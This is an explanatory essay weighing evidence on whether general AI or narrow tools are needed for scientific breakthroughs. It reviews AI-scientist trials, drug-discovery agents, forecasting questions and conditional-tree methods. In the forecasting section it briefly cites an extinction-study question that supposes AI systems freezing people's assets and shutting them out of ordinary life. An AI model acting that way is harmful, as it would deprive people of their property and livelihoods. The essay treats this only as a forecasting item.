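Machine learning is the easiest field in which to test an AI scientist, because its experiments run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. Given a broad theme, it proposes ideas, discards those that resemble published work, writes and runs the experiment code, and drafts a paper.

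The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it after this first round of review, before a final decision, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome.

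That is a success, but by a low standard. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it. People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, although nobody edited the papers.

Lu and colleagues expect later versions to do much better, because the papers' scores rose with each generation of language model. But these scores are weaker evidence than rising scores from people would be, because they came from an automated reviewer that was far more lenient than human reviewers, though about as accurate overall. It would have accepted 52% of the papers that the 2025 conference rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers, from an earlier experiment, was 17%.

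Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, distrust even human peer review as a test of AI-written research. They cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results.

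Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given two research questions, six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for computing. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a type of model for tables learned from. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

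The agents' opening ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved to less interesting ones. In the project on tables, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The agents repeatedly received automated feedback that their drafts were too weak, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

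This study comes closest to filling in the middle column, because human researchers had already answered the same questions. But they had taken months, and nobody gave human researchers the same six days. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews, and the logs for one of the two papers, so others can check their interpretation.

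Two papers are a small sample, and one model's failure may soon be out of date. A second run on the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same weaknesses, although that agent did find a real dataset and used its whole budget in just over two days. For now, the study suggests that agents can do the engineering in AI research but people still have to supply the judgement. This is evidence that these agents are not sufficient on their own, but it does little to settle whether general AI is needed, since researchers who hand their engineering to an agent might finish far sooner than researchers who can't.

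### Biology with people at the bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to propose drugs for a disease, analyse the test results and propose better drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. It then searched about 400 papers on that process and ranked 30 existing drugs.

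People tested the top five candidates on cultured cells, and Robin analyzed the data and found that one of them, Y-27632, increased the uptake of debris. It used this result to propose more drugs. People tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin's analysis put uptake with ripasudil at 7.5 times the untreated level, while a human analysis of the same experiment put it at 1.75 times. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions. This is true of the direction of the effect, but the fourfold disagreement about its size is a good reason to keep a scientist involved.

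*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) slightly overstates the AI's role in claiming that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Scientists used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get, instead of the test material Robin had suggested. They also wrote detailed instructions for the analysis, and experts' preferences shaped the program that ranked the drugs.

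*Nature* published the work in May 2026, with further tests in human retinal cells and a second proposed drug, KL001. The claims were by then more modest: the preprint had reported "a novel treatment", while the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) refers to "promising therapeutic candidates". According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and the developers expect a scientist always to be involved.

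Robin's developers also argue from past delays, listing drugs whose new uses doctors recognised long after the key facts were published, including ketamine for depression (22 years) and KarXT (13 years). If ripasudil's new use would otherwise have gone unrecognised as long, Robin saved more than the five-year threshold used in earlier examples. But the developers chose these cases, and somebody might have made this connection soon. Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 helps such cells take up debris, and scientists had already suggested drugs of the same class for the wet form of the disease. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some readers called the idea obvious in retrospect.

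A narrower program might also have made the connection. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that chose the steps with a fixed script. The script still relies on general models from OpenAI and Anthropic to read papers and compare drugs, so Robin counts as general under the working rule. As with AlphaEvolve, that would change if a specialised model could do the same work equally well. In Robin's case, this would be a model trained only on biomedical text.

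Biomni, from Stanford University, covers more of biology but less of the scientific process. *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a general-purpose biomedical agent, and *Science* published the work in July 2026. The agent launched with 68 databases, 108 software packages and 82 tools, according to Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*. Biomni's larger jobs include analyzing wearable-sensor data, including 227 nights of sleep, in ten steps and processing gene-activity data from more than 336,000 cell nuclei, according to Scripps AI Enablement.

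Biomni still can't do most physical experiments, and its makers stress that a scientist has to verify its output because it can be plausible but wrong, epocrates reports. More than 10,000 laboratories already use a prototype, according to Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research*. Such wide use suggests that Biomni saves work, but it doesn't show how much sooner any laboratory reaches a result. According to Biomni's website, it can do in minutes what normally takes weeks, but by Amdahl's law that speedup would barely shorten a project that spends years on experiments.

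### The A-Lab materials

An earlier dispute shows how an autonomous laboratory can go wrong after the robots have finished the experiments. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, partly by learning from published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray patterns of the products. Other software then used the patterns to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

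Chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, in which atoms of different elements share positions in the crystal. The predictions had given each element its own positions, which made the compounds look new. The Berkeley team maintained that it had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do, even if a person would have analysed the patterns more carefully.

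The A-Lab used specialised models, so its difficulties are not evidence against general agents. They better support the view that other limits hold back science, because faster synthesis didn't help when the software misread the measurements. A general system might do better if it could recognise a doubtful diffraction pattern as an experienced chemist does.

### Whether today's agents could ever work alone

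Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that such failures come from how developers train and use these systems, and that larger models and better software around them won't be enough to fix them. They exempt mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. Their argument about the natural sciences has four premises.

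**People choose the problems, and AI may lead them to choose badly.** Bisht and colleagues argue that scientists who use machine learning drift towards questions that are easy to measure, citing Hao and colleagues' finding about narrower topics as evidence. A program can search for a battery material that conducts ions well, but people have to decide whether conductivity, cost or ease of manufacture matters most. Agents sometimes find questions of their own, but when Claude noticed the repeats next to its enzyme, it was choosing a detail to pursue rather than a field.

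**The training text leaves out practical laboratory knowledge.** Papers rarely mention failed experiments or the small adjustments that make a method work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed reactions and found that it chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. This supports the premise, but it also suggests that recording failures could be a remedy, and the model that benefited was a narrow one.

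**Training makes the models propose similar ideas.** Developers train language models to give answers that human raters prefer, which reduces variety. To look for this effect, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses extending 102 published papers. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, not much below the 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten models contained only 3.6.

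That is useful evidence against treating agreement between several AI systems as independent confirmation, but weaker evidence that AI can't have a good idea. All the models were reading the same paper, and they were compared only with each other, so we don't know how much ten human scientists would have differed. Bisht and colleagues answer that scientists correct each other through replication and criticism, while a second AI system may repeat the first one's mistake.

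**Nothing in the process teaches the agent that an experiment contradicted its hypothesis.** Most benchmarks reward one correct answer, while an investigation requires a scientist to change course as results come in. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. They also point to GNoME, a DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of these by the time GNoME was published. Robin is a partial counterexample, because its second list of drugs depended on the results of the first. However, it did not have to abandon its original hypothesis, which is harder.

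In their study of agent runs, Bisht and colleagues found that the underlying language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%. They reasonably conclude that better software can't make up for a weak model. But a better model could still improve success, so the results don't fully support the claim that scale won't help.

If all four premises are true, agents can't replace scientists. But Bisht and colleagues say that agents already work well as "co-scientists", with people in charge of at least one part of the process, and general AI could still be necessary in that role. If a biologist with a general agent would find a cure in 5 years and a biologist with narrow tools would take 25, patients would get the cure 20 years sooner even though the agent isn't autonomous.

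### Better predictions and new theories

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI predicts very well within an existing theory but is not set up to replace the theory with a simpler one. By the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had many separate laws of electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a few equations, which also implied the existence of undetected waves that eventually made radio possible. An AI system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them all without suggesting that anyone look for radio waves.

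The essay's medical example shows how the data themselves can obscure the true cause. William Farr mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found more on low ground. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected there, but low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak and still recommended moving uphill.

This objection applies more strongly to systems that learn from one kind of measurement than to language models, which are also trained on arguments about what the measurements mean. A language model could in principle have been trained on both Farr's figures and the work of John Snow, who blamed the water. It is harder to say whether it would have favored Snow's explanation over that of most doctors, because Bisht and colleagues found that models keep closely to the same ideas.

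The distinction also matters more for some benefits than for others. A new theory of gravity would be a benefit to knowledge. Rentosertib and the melanoma vaccine required no new theory of that kind, and many future treatments may not either. If so, AI that only makes better predictions could deliver many of the health benefits, and a narrow system might be enough.

### The rediscovery test

Hassabis has proposed training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. This would test the distinction directly, because the answer wouldn't be in the training data and physicists already know what it looks like.

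Computer scientists have long tried to make programs rediscover known results. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, which combined simple concepts and kept the results that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but Asimov Press notes that many of its discoveries were implicit in how Lenat had encoded the mathematics. More recently, a group including researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of small language models, on dated historical text, with one model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. The group built the models to study how people of the time saw the world, so they are a step towards the method but not an attempt to rediscover physics.

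Later knowledge can leak into such a model in several ways. A scanned book from 1905 may include an introduction from 1960, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Developers usually train a model further to answer questions, and any examples they take from a modern model may contain modern physics. The questions can also give away the answer. For example, a question about gravity and the geometry of space already contains a large part of Einstein's idea.

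Even without leakage, a 1910 cutoff would give the model much of the groundwork. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The model would have to complete a theory already begun, so an earlier cutoff would be a stricter test of originality.

The grading needs as much care as the training. The model should have to choose its own best theory. If it writes 1,000 theories and a physicist who knows general relativity picks the closest one, the physicist has done much of the work of discovery. The theory should also have to do more than fit known data, because Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light, initially explained the experiments about as well as special relativity did. For general relativity,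 the graders could require the correct figures for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about, and for the bending of starlight, which they had not yet measured.

Failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might never have learned physics properly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words that today's models learn from. Researchers could check by first giving the model problems that physicists of 1910 could solve. If it solved those and still failed to find the theory, the failure would be stronger evidence that it lacked originality.

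Success would refute the claim that such models can only predict within existing theories. But it wouldn't show that science needs them, because Einstein finished general relativity in 1915 without one. To show need, researchers would have to use a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, so they would have no answer to grade against. As a compromise, shadow evaluations use known but unpublished answers, which the model can't have read, although these discoveries are much smaller than Einstein's.

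### OpenAI's target for March 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage, and it kept the 2028 date. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on open-ended tasks, so the two reports are compatible.

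The 2028 date is OpenAI's target for its own product, and the company has an interest both in announcing the target and in declaring it met. A judgment from outsiders would be better evidence. They could repeat the shadow evaluations with a few dozen unpublished papers and count how many the original authors would accept.

Meeting the target would show that general AI is sufficient for research in a field where experiments run on computers. It wouldn't show that the same system could find a drug target, because the A-Lab's problems and Robin's dependence on people both arose from physical experiments. It could still indirectly strengthen the case that general AI is needed, if automated researchers designed AlphaFold's successors many years before people would have.

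Missing the target would be much weaker evidence than meeting it. Suppose the chance of meeting it on time is 0.3 if general AI is necessary for most major benefits and 0.2 if it isn't. Success would then multiply the odds that general AI is necessary by 1.5, while failure would multiply them by 0.875. A delay of a few months could come from a shortage of computing power or a pause for safety. If OpenAI were still failing in 2035, after several generations of stronger models, Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years would look much less likely. Major scientific benefits might still require general AI, but it would take longer to arrive.

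## Why neither side has stated its tests

OpenAI has given a date for its automated researcher, but nobody prominent in the dispute over narrow and general AI seems to have published anything as definite about which kind science needs. Aguirre, Amodei, Barnett and von Wendt all make factual claims, but none of them appears to have named an observation that would make them change sides. A few people have come close to naming one.

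Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years is numerical and could fail. But the period starts only when powerful AI arrives, so after a slow decade he could say that it hadn't arrived yet. Marcus ridicules another of Amodei's predictions, that lifespans could double within a decade. Nobody could observe that doubling directly in ten years, although a steep fall in death rates at every age would suggest it. Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether general AI is needed. If general AI delivered only 20 years of progress in ten, Amodei's forecast would have failed, but narrow tools might have delivered only 12.

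Sam Altman made a looser claim in September 2025, when he wrote, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Transformer puts the power already available to AI data centres worldwide at about 30 gigawatts. That figure doesn't refute him, because he said "maybe" and gave no date.

Javorsky proposes asking, for every problem, whether a shortage of intelligence is holding up progress and, if so, whether current AI could solve it, but she sets no threshold for the answers. Hassabis's test with a 1910 cutoff is more definite, but it would measure a model's originality, not how much sooner general AI would bring a cure.

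### The Foresight Institute's scenarios

The project closest to a public test of narrow AI is AI Pathways, launched in 2025 by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios for 2035, one about decentralised and defensive technology and the other about a world that builds controllable tools, many of them narrow, instead of autonomous agents. *AI Pathways* presents the second scenario, "Tool AI", as a way to explore whether narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Aguirre and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic contributed to it.

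Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about "key milestones in each future", which stay open for forecasts until 2030. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people who wrote the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

A milestone would separate the two views only if one view made it more probable than the other did. The Tool AI scenario makes such a milestone hard to find because it assumes that society holds back from autonomous agents, while companies are in fact building them. Suppose the milestone were a new class of antibiotic by 2030. If the antibiotic arrived, general agents might have helped to find it. If it didn't, defenders of Tool AI could say that the world had never tried their plan. A better test would have to specify which systems did the work and what would have happened without them. Foresight Institute doesn't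 claim that its project settles the matter, and its announcement describes the scenarios as starting points for critique that are "not predictions or endorsements".

### What forecasters have asked elsewhere

People have also written questions about AI and medicine on Manifold, a site where users bet with play money. Three of these questions show how much depends on the wording.

| Question | What counts | Difficulty |
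|---|---|---|
| Will the FDA approve an AI-developed cure before 2030? | A complete cure, more than 50% effective, for a previously incurable illness affecting at least a million people; the company credits AI with key steps | Any kind of AI will do |
| How many AI-generated drugs will the FDA approve by the end of 2030? | Drugs whose molecular structure came from AI | Choosing the target doesn't count |
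| Will a drug designed with an AlphaFold-like system pass phase 1 by the end of 2025? | A safe drug with commercial potential, in whose design the system played a crucial role | Success was likely under every view |

*The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* sets a demanding medical standard, but a company could meet it with a narrow model, a general agent or both. Approval would be evidence against the other-limits view but would not affect the other two.

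*How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* has stricter rules about what the AI must have done, and excludes drugs for which AI only identified the target. If a general agent worked out the cause of a disease and chemists then made the molecule in the ordinary way, the drug would not count. Amodei expects this sort of contribution from his virtual biologist, so even an accurate count would be a poor test of his view.

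The third question, *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass*, does name a specialised system. It resolved yes because of GB-0895, an antibody for asthma. But most drugs from AI-focused companies pass phase 1, and even someone who firmly believes general AI is needed would have expected at least one such drug to pass.

### Cancer as a test that both sides accept

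In August 2026 Amodei wrote that people distrust the AI industry and that a glossy advertising campaign would not help. According to the extract in Willison (2026), he said most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Marcus, who disagrees with Amodei on most things, calls cancer "the real test of AI".

Whether a promised cure arrives would show whether AI companies keep their promises, but it would be much less useful for finding out which kind of AI was necessary, because laboratories have both kinds and would use whatever worked. Suppose the chance of a cure for a common cancer by 2040 is 0.3 if narrow AI is sufficient, 0.3 if general AI is necessary and 0.05 if other limits hold back progress. If each view starts with a probability of one third, a cure would raise the first two to 0.46 each and cut the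 third to 0.08. If no cure came, the first two would fall to 0.30 each and the third would rise to 0.40. Either way, the odds between the narrow and general AI views would stay at 1 to 1.

A real cure would also come with a record of who did what, which could change how likely it seems that general AI is needed. But people are quick to claim a success for their own side before anyone has checked the record. When the Moderna–Merck vaccine made headlines in August, many people in Silicon Valley posted that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer called this "a huge stretch", since the vaccine involved a modest kind of machine learning that biologists have used for years.

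People would also disagree about what counts as curing cancer, since a cure for one form of leukaemia would satisfy only some of them.

### Vague terms and distant outcomes

Several explanations for the missing tests are plausible, and more than one may be true.

The most obvious explanation is that people haven't defined their terms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the term AGI as though they agreed on its meaning. They also describe "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The promise that AGI will cure cancer fits this description well, because it leaves open which cancers and how.

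The confusion over definitions is well documented, but it's less clear that it prevents anyone from naming a test. A hobbyist wrote a Manifold question about a cure that specifies the number of patients, the success rate and the deadline in a single paragraph. A shortage of definitions would hardly stop someone who runs a laboratory or an institute from being as precise if they wanted to be. Both sides may be vague partly because they don't want a test.

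The long wait for results is a better excuse. Drug development is deliberately slow to keep patients safe, as the pharmacologist David Siderovski says in Fortune (2025). An author who named a new cure as a test in 2026 might wait until 2036 for the result, and by then the decision about whether to build general AI would probably have been made by default. But the wait explains only why nobody has a final answer, not why there are no interim tests, since a protein-design experiment takes weeks and a phase 2 trial takes a few years.

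### What a failed test would cost

A cynical explanation is that both sides are trying to persuade people, and naming a test could hurt their case more than help it. A company that fails a test it named may lose investors, while passing would persuade few people who didn't already believe.

In an article about Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, The Verge (2024) complained that AI executives have "mastered the art of grand promises before massive fundraising." It also cited Altman, who predicted superintelligence in "a few thousand days" shortly before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Three thousand days is about eight years and five thousand is nearly fourteen, so investors would have to wait that long to find out whether he was wrong. Javorsky suspects that at worst companies use the hope of a cure to raise money and deflect criticism.

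The timing of these essays is documented, but the motive is conjecture. An executive who sincerely expected AI to cure cancer would say so when asking for money, just as an insincere one would. Amodei's August post also fits poorly with the cynical reading. According to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, he made that concession about the industry while Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that backers expected to value it at $2 trillion. Admitting this before a listing was risky, though it may have been good publicity.

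Vague promises also carry risks. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology, told Transformer that companies which raise money to cure all disease and then don't may be "poisoning the well" for everyone else. AI companies will sometimes name a date, as OpenAI did with its 2028 target, but that target concerns what a model can do in OpenAI's own offices. A cure also depends on regulators and patients, whom no company controls, and that may be enough to make executives cautious.

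Nonprofits also have an incentive not to state a test. If the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre and Javorsky work, predicted that AI tools would cut cancer deaths by a fifth before 2035 and they didn't, its opponents would quote the failure in hearings. Nobody has shown that this is why the institute hasn't made such a prediction.

### A dispute that is mainly about danger

Aguirre's case for Tool AI starts from the danger of AGI and offers the benefits of tools as reassurance. The notes to a Future of Life Institute interview about his essay series *A Better Path for AI* list races for attention and superintelligence, the concentration of power, liability and international cooperation. The Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) is about the AI Pathways project and runs for more than an hour, of which the chapter called "Tool AI Benefits" takes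 five and a half minutes. The Institute has also used forecasters, but to forecast risk and policy. For that separate project, also called AI Pathways, the Institute and Metaculus brought together about 20 people.

Some simple arithmetic shows why people worried about extinction might not bother to measure the benefits. At Barnett's rate of almost 100 million deaths for each year of delay, and counting only people alive now, a reduction in extinction risk is worth a delay of up to:

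years of delay = risk reduction × 8 billion / 100 million

Each percentage point of risk reduction justifies waiting a little under ten months, so twenty points justify sixteen years. Someone who thinks a sixteen-year delay would lower the risk by that much can support it even if narrow tools save nobody, and the tools' performance is not a crux for them. It matters much more to someone who thinks a ten-year delay would lower the risk by five points. That reduction alone justifies only about four years, so the decision depends on how many people narrow tools could save during the delay.

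Some people would accept a delay without calculating the tradeoff. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to wait longer for a cure, even if it means losing her fertility, if that lets society approach AI more carefully.

Defenders of Tool AI may see it as temporary. In the comments on the Foresight Institute's launch post, a project member recalled that interviewees saw Tool AI as a great solution, "but mostly interim". On this view, society could still build AGI later, once it was better prepared, so people who hold it only have to believe that narrow tools will do well enough for now.

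This explanation is well supported for Aguirre and von Wendt, who both say that safety is their reason. It fails for Barnett, whose argument is about the lives that faster progress would save, and for Javorsky, who has written at length about what cancer patients need. Both had strong reason to study the benefits closely, but neither named a test.

### The missing comparison

The world in which only narrow systems improve will probably never exist. A forecasting site could ask what would happen to cancer deaths by 2040 if governments stopped developing general AI in 2027. But sites normally cancel such a question when the condition isn't met, so each side could keep its own estimate without being shown wrong.

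That is the best explanation for the lack of a decisive test, and it requires no assumptions about anyone's motives. It doesn't justify the lack of partial tests, such as experiments that withhold new general models from some teams. A panel could also judge what would have happened without general AI. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) suggests a "resolution council" to decide questions that can't be settled any other way. Its judgement would be subjective, but it would allow bets on those questions to be settled.

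AlphaFold adds to the problem, because both Amodei and his critics count it as a success for their side. Javorsky credits its focus on one well-defined problem. According to Fortune (2026), David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, told an interviewer that predicting protein structures is perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. He concludes that companies should build many more narrow models, because biology doesn't follow the rules of human language. A defender of general AI could conclude from the same figure that solving the other 999 problems one by one would take far too long. Marcus quotes Ricks on the weakness of language models in biology to support his own call for a deeper kind of AI.

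If the two sides had written down what they expected of AlphaFold before it appeared, one of them might have been surprised. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when researchers don't separate exploring from testing, results nobody predicted can come to look like planned ones. Something similar may have happened with AlphaFold. People may also have stopped looking for better tests because they already had AlphaFold, but this is only a guess.

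### When it is reasonable to decline

A careful person might refuse to name a test because all the available ones are bad. Suppose the AlphaFold-like drug had a 0.9 probability of succeeding in phase 1 if narrow systems are enough and 0.8 if they aren't. After a success, someone who began at even odds should be only 53% confident that narrow systems are enough. It would be foolish to promise to change sides on that evidence, or to demand that an opponent do so. A bad test can also distort the work it is meant to measure. If drug approvals decided the argument, companies could win it with slightly altered versions of existing pills.

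This is a good reply to anyone who insists on one particular test. Popper asked for criteria of refutation, but he didn't ask people to accept a criterion just because it was easy to check. The reply is weaker for authors who want governments to halt a technology or investors to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it, because their recommendations already depend on an estimate of the benefits. Aguirre could reject phase 1 trials as a test of Tool AI and still say how many years' delay in curing cancer would make him reconsider.

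## Forecasting questions that would separate the answers

People are more likely to name a test if asked for one. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried this with the debate over whether AI will cause human extinction. Interviewers asked people which earlier events would change their minds, and other forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each event (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The method should also suit the dispute over narrow and general AI, where the final answer is just as far away.

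### How conditional trees work

A conditional tree links a distant "ultimate question" to earlier events that would make one answer more likely. In this study, the ultimate question was whether AI would cut the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The work had six steps:

1. Interviewers spent about an hour with each of 24 people, of whom 21 were experts and three were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction.
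2. The interviewee listed events that might happen by an early date, often 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and had to change that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability, assuming that it had happened.
3. They usually did the same for two later dates, which made a path of increasingly strong warning signs.
4. Question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules. One of them asks whether AI systems will shut people out of ordinary life. AI freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year would be enough for a yes.
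5. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the Institute used their answers to help choose a shorter list.
6. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They estimated how likely the event was and how far it would move their probability of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

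The factor of nine probably overstates the method's advantage. The Institute had already filtered the interview questions for informativeness, partly with quick estimates from the same eight people, while it chose the platform questions for their popularity. With only eight forecasters, one enthusiastic person could raise a question's average, and every question had at least one forecaster who expected to learn little or nothing from it. The scores are all people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions start to resolve.

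Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was. The interview process also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

To use the method here, forecasters would need an ultimate question such as "Will a panel in 2050 find that the general-necessity view holds for more than half of the benefits on an agreed list?" They should interview equal numbers from each of the three camps. Most of the experts in the extinction study were already worried about AI, and a similar imbalance here would produce questions that interest only one side.

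### How much a question is worth

The value of information (VOI) is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their belief about another. Call the ultimate question U and the possible crux c. The study's definition, in symbols, is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of U if the crux comes out yes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

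KL(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The VOI is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by the highest VOI any question could have for that person. This gives the share of uncertainty that the person expects the question to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives the general-necessity view a probability of 0.50, which makes the maximum exactly 1 bit. Two questions are on offer:

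| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Belief after a yes | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Belief after a no | 0.414 | 0.41 |
| Divergence after a yes (bits) | 0.1187 | 0.0003 |
| Divergence after a no (bits) | 0.0213 | 0.0235 |
| Value of information (bits) | 0.0505 | 0.0026 |

For question A, the sum is 0.3 × 0.1187 + 0.7 × 0.0213, or about 5% of the maximum. For question B, the sum is about 0.3%, so A is roughly 19 times as informative. An answer of no would move the forecaster about equally far on either question, but B has only a one in ten chance of getting that answer. Question B is like asking whether a drug will pass phase 1 when nearly everyone expects it to.

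The beliefs in each column have to average to the starting belief (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.414 = 0.50). If they don't, the forecaster expects to change their mind in a predictable direction and ought to do so now.

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much of a disagreement between two people a question should remove:

VOD = D(now) − [P(c) × D(after a yes) + P(not c) × D(after a no)]

D, the distance between their beliefs, is the sum of KL(a, b) and KL(b, a). The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds.

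Ana and Ben, the two invented forecasters from earlier, now both accept Ben's stronger commitment that, if general AI is necessary, agents built on a named future generation of models have a 0.9 chance of doubling the yield.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in general necessity now | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Belief if agents double the yield | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Belief if they don't | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the doubling | 0.26 | 0.66 |

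Ana and Ben are now 1.61 bits apart. The compromise probability of a doubling is 0.45, and the expected distance after the experiment is 0.70 bits, so the experiment should remove about 57% of the disagreement. VOD can also be negative, which means the two people expect the answer to increase their disagreement. That would happen if Ben took a failure as proof that the experiment was badly run, while Ana accepted the result.

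### What existing questions measure

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe in detail. The panel has 339 experts. Two of its questions concern AI in science, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers, from August and September 2025:

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Middle half of experts, 2040 |
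|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% | About 10–50% |
| Probability that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30–81% |

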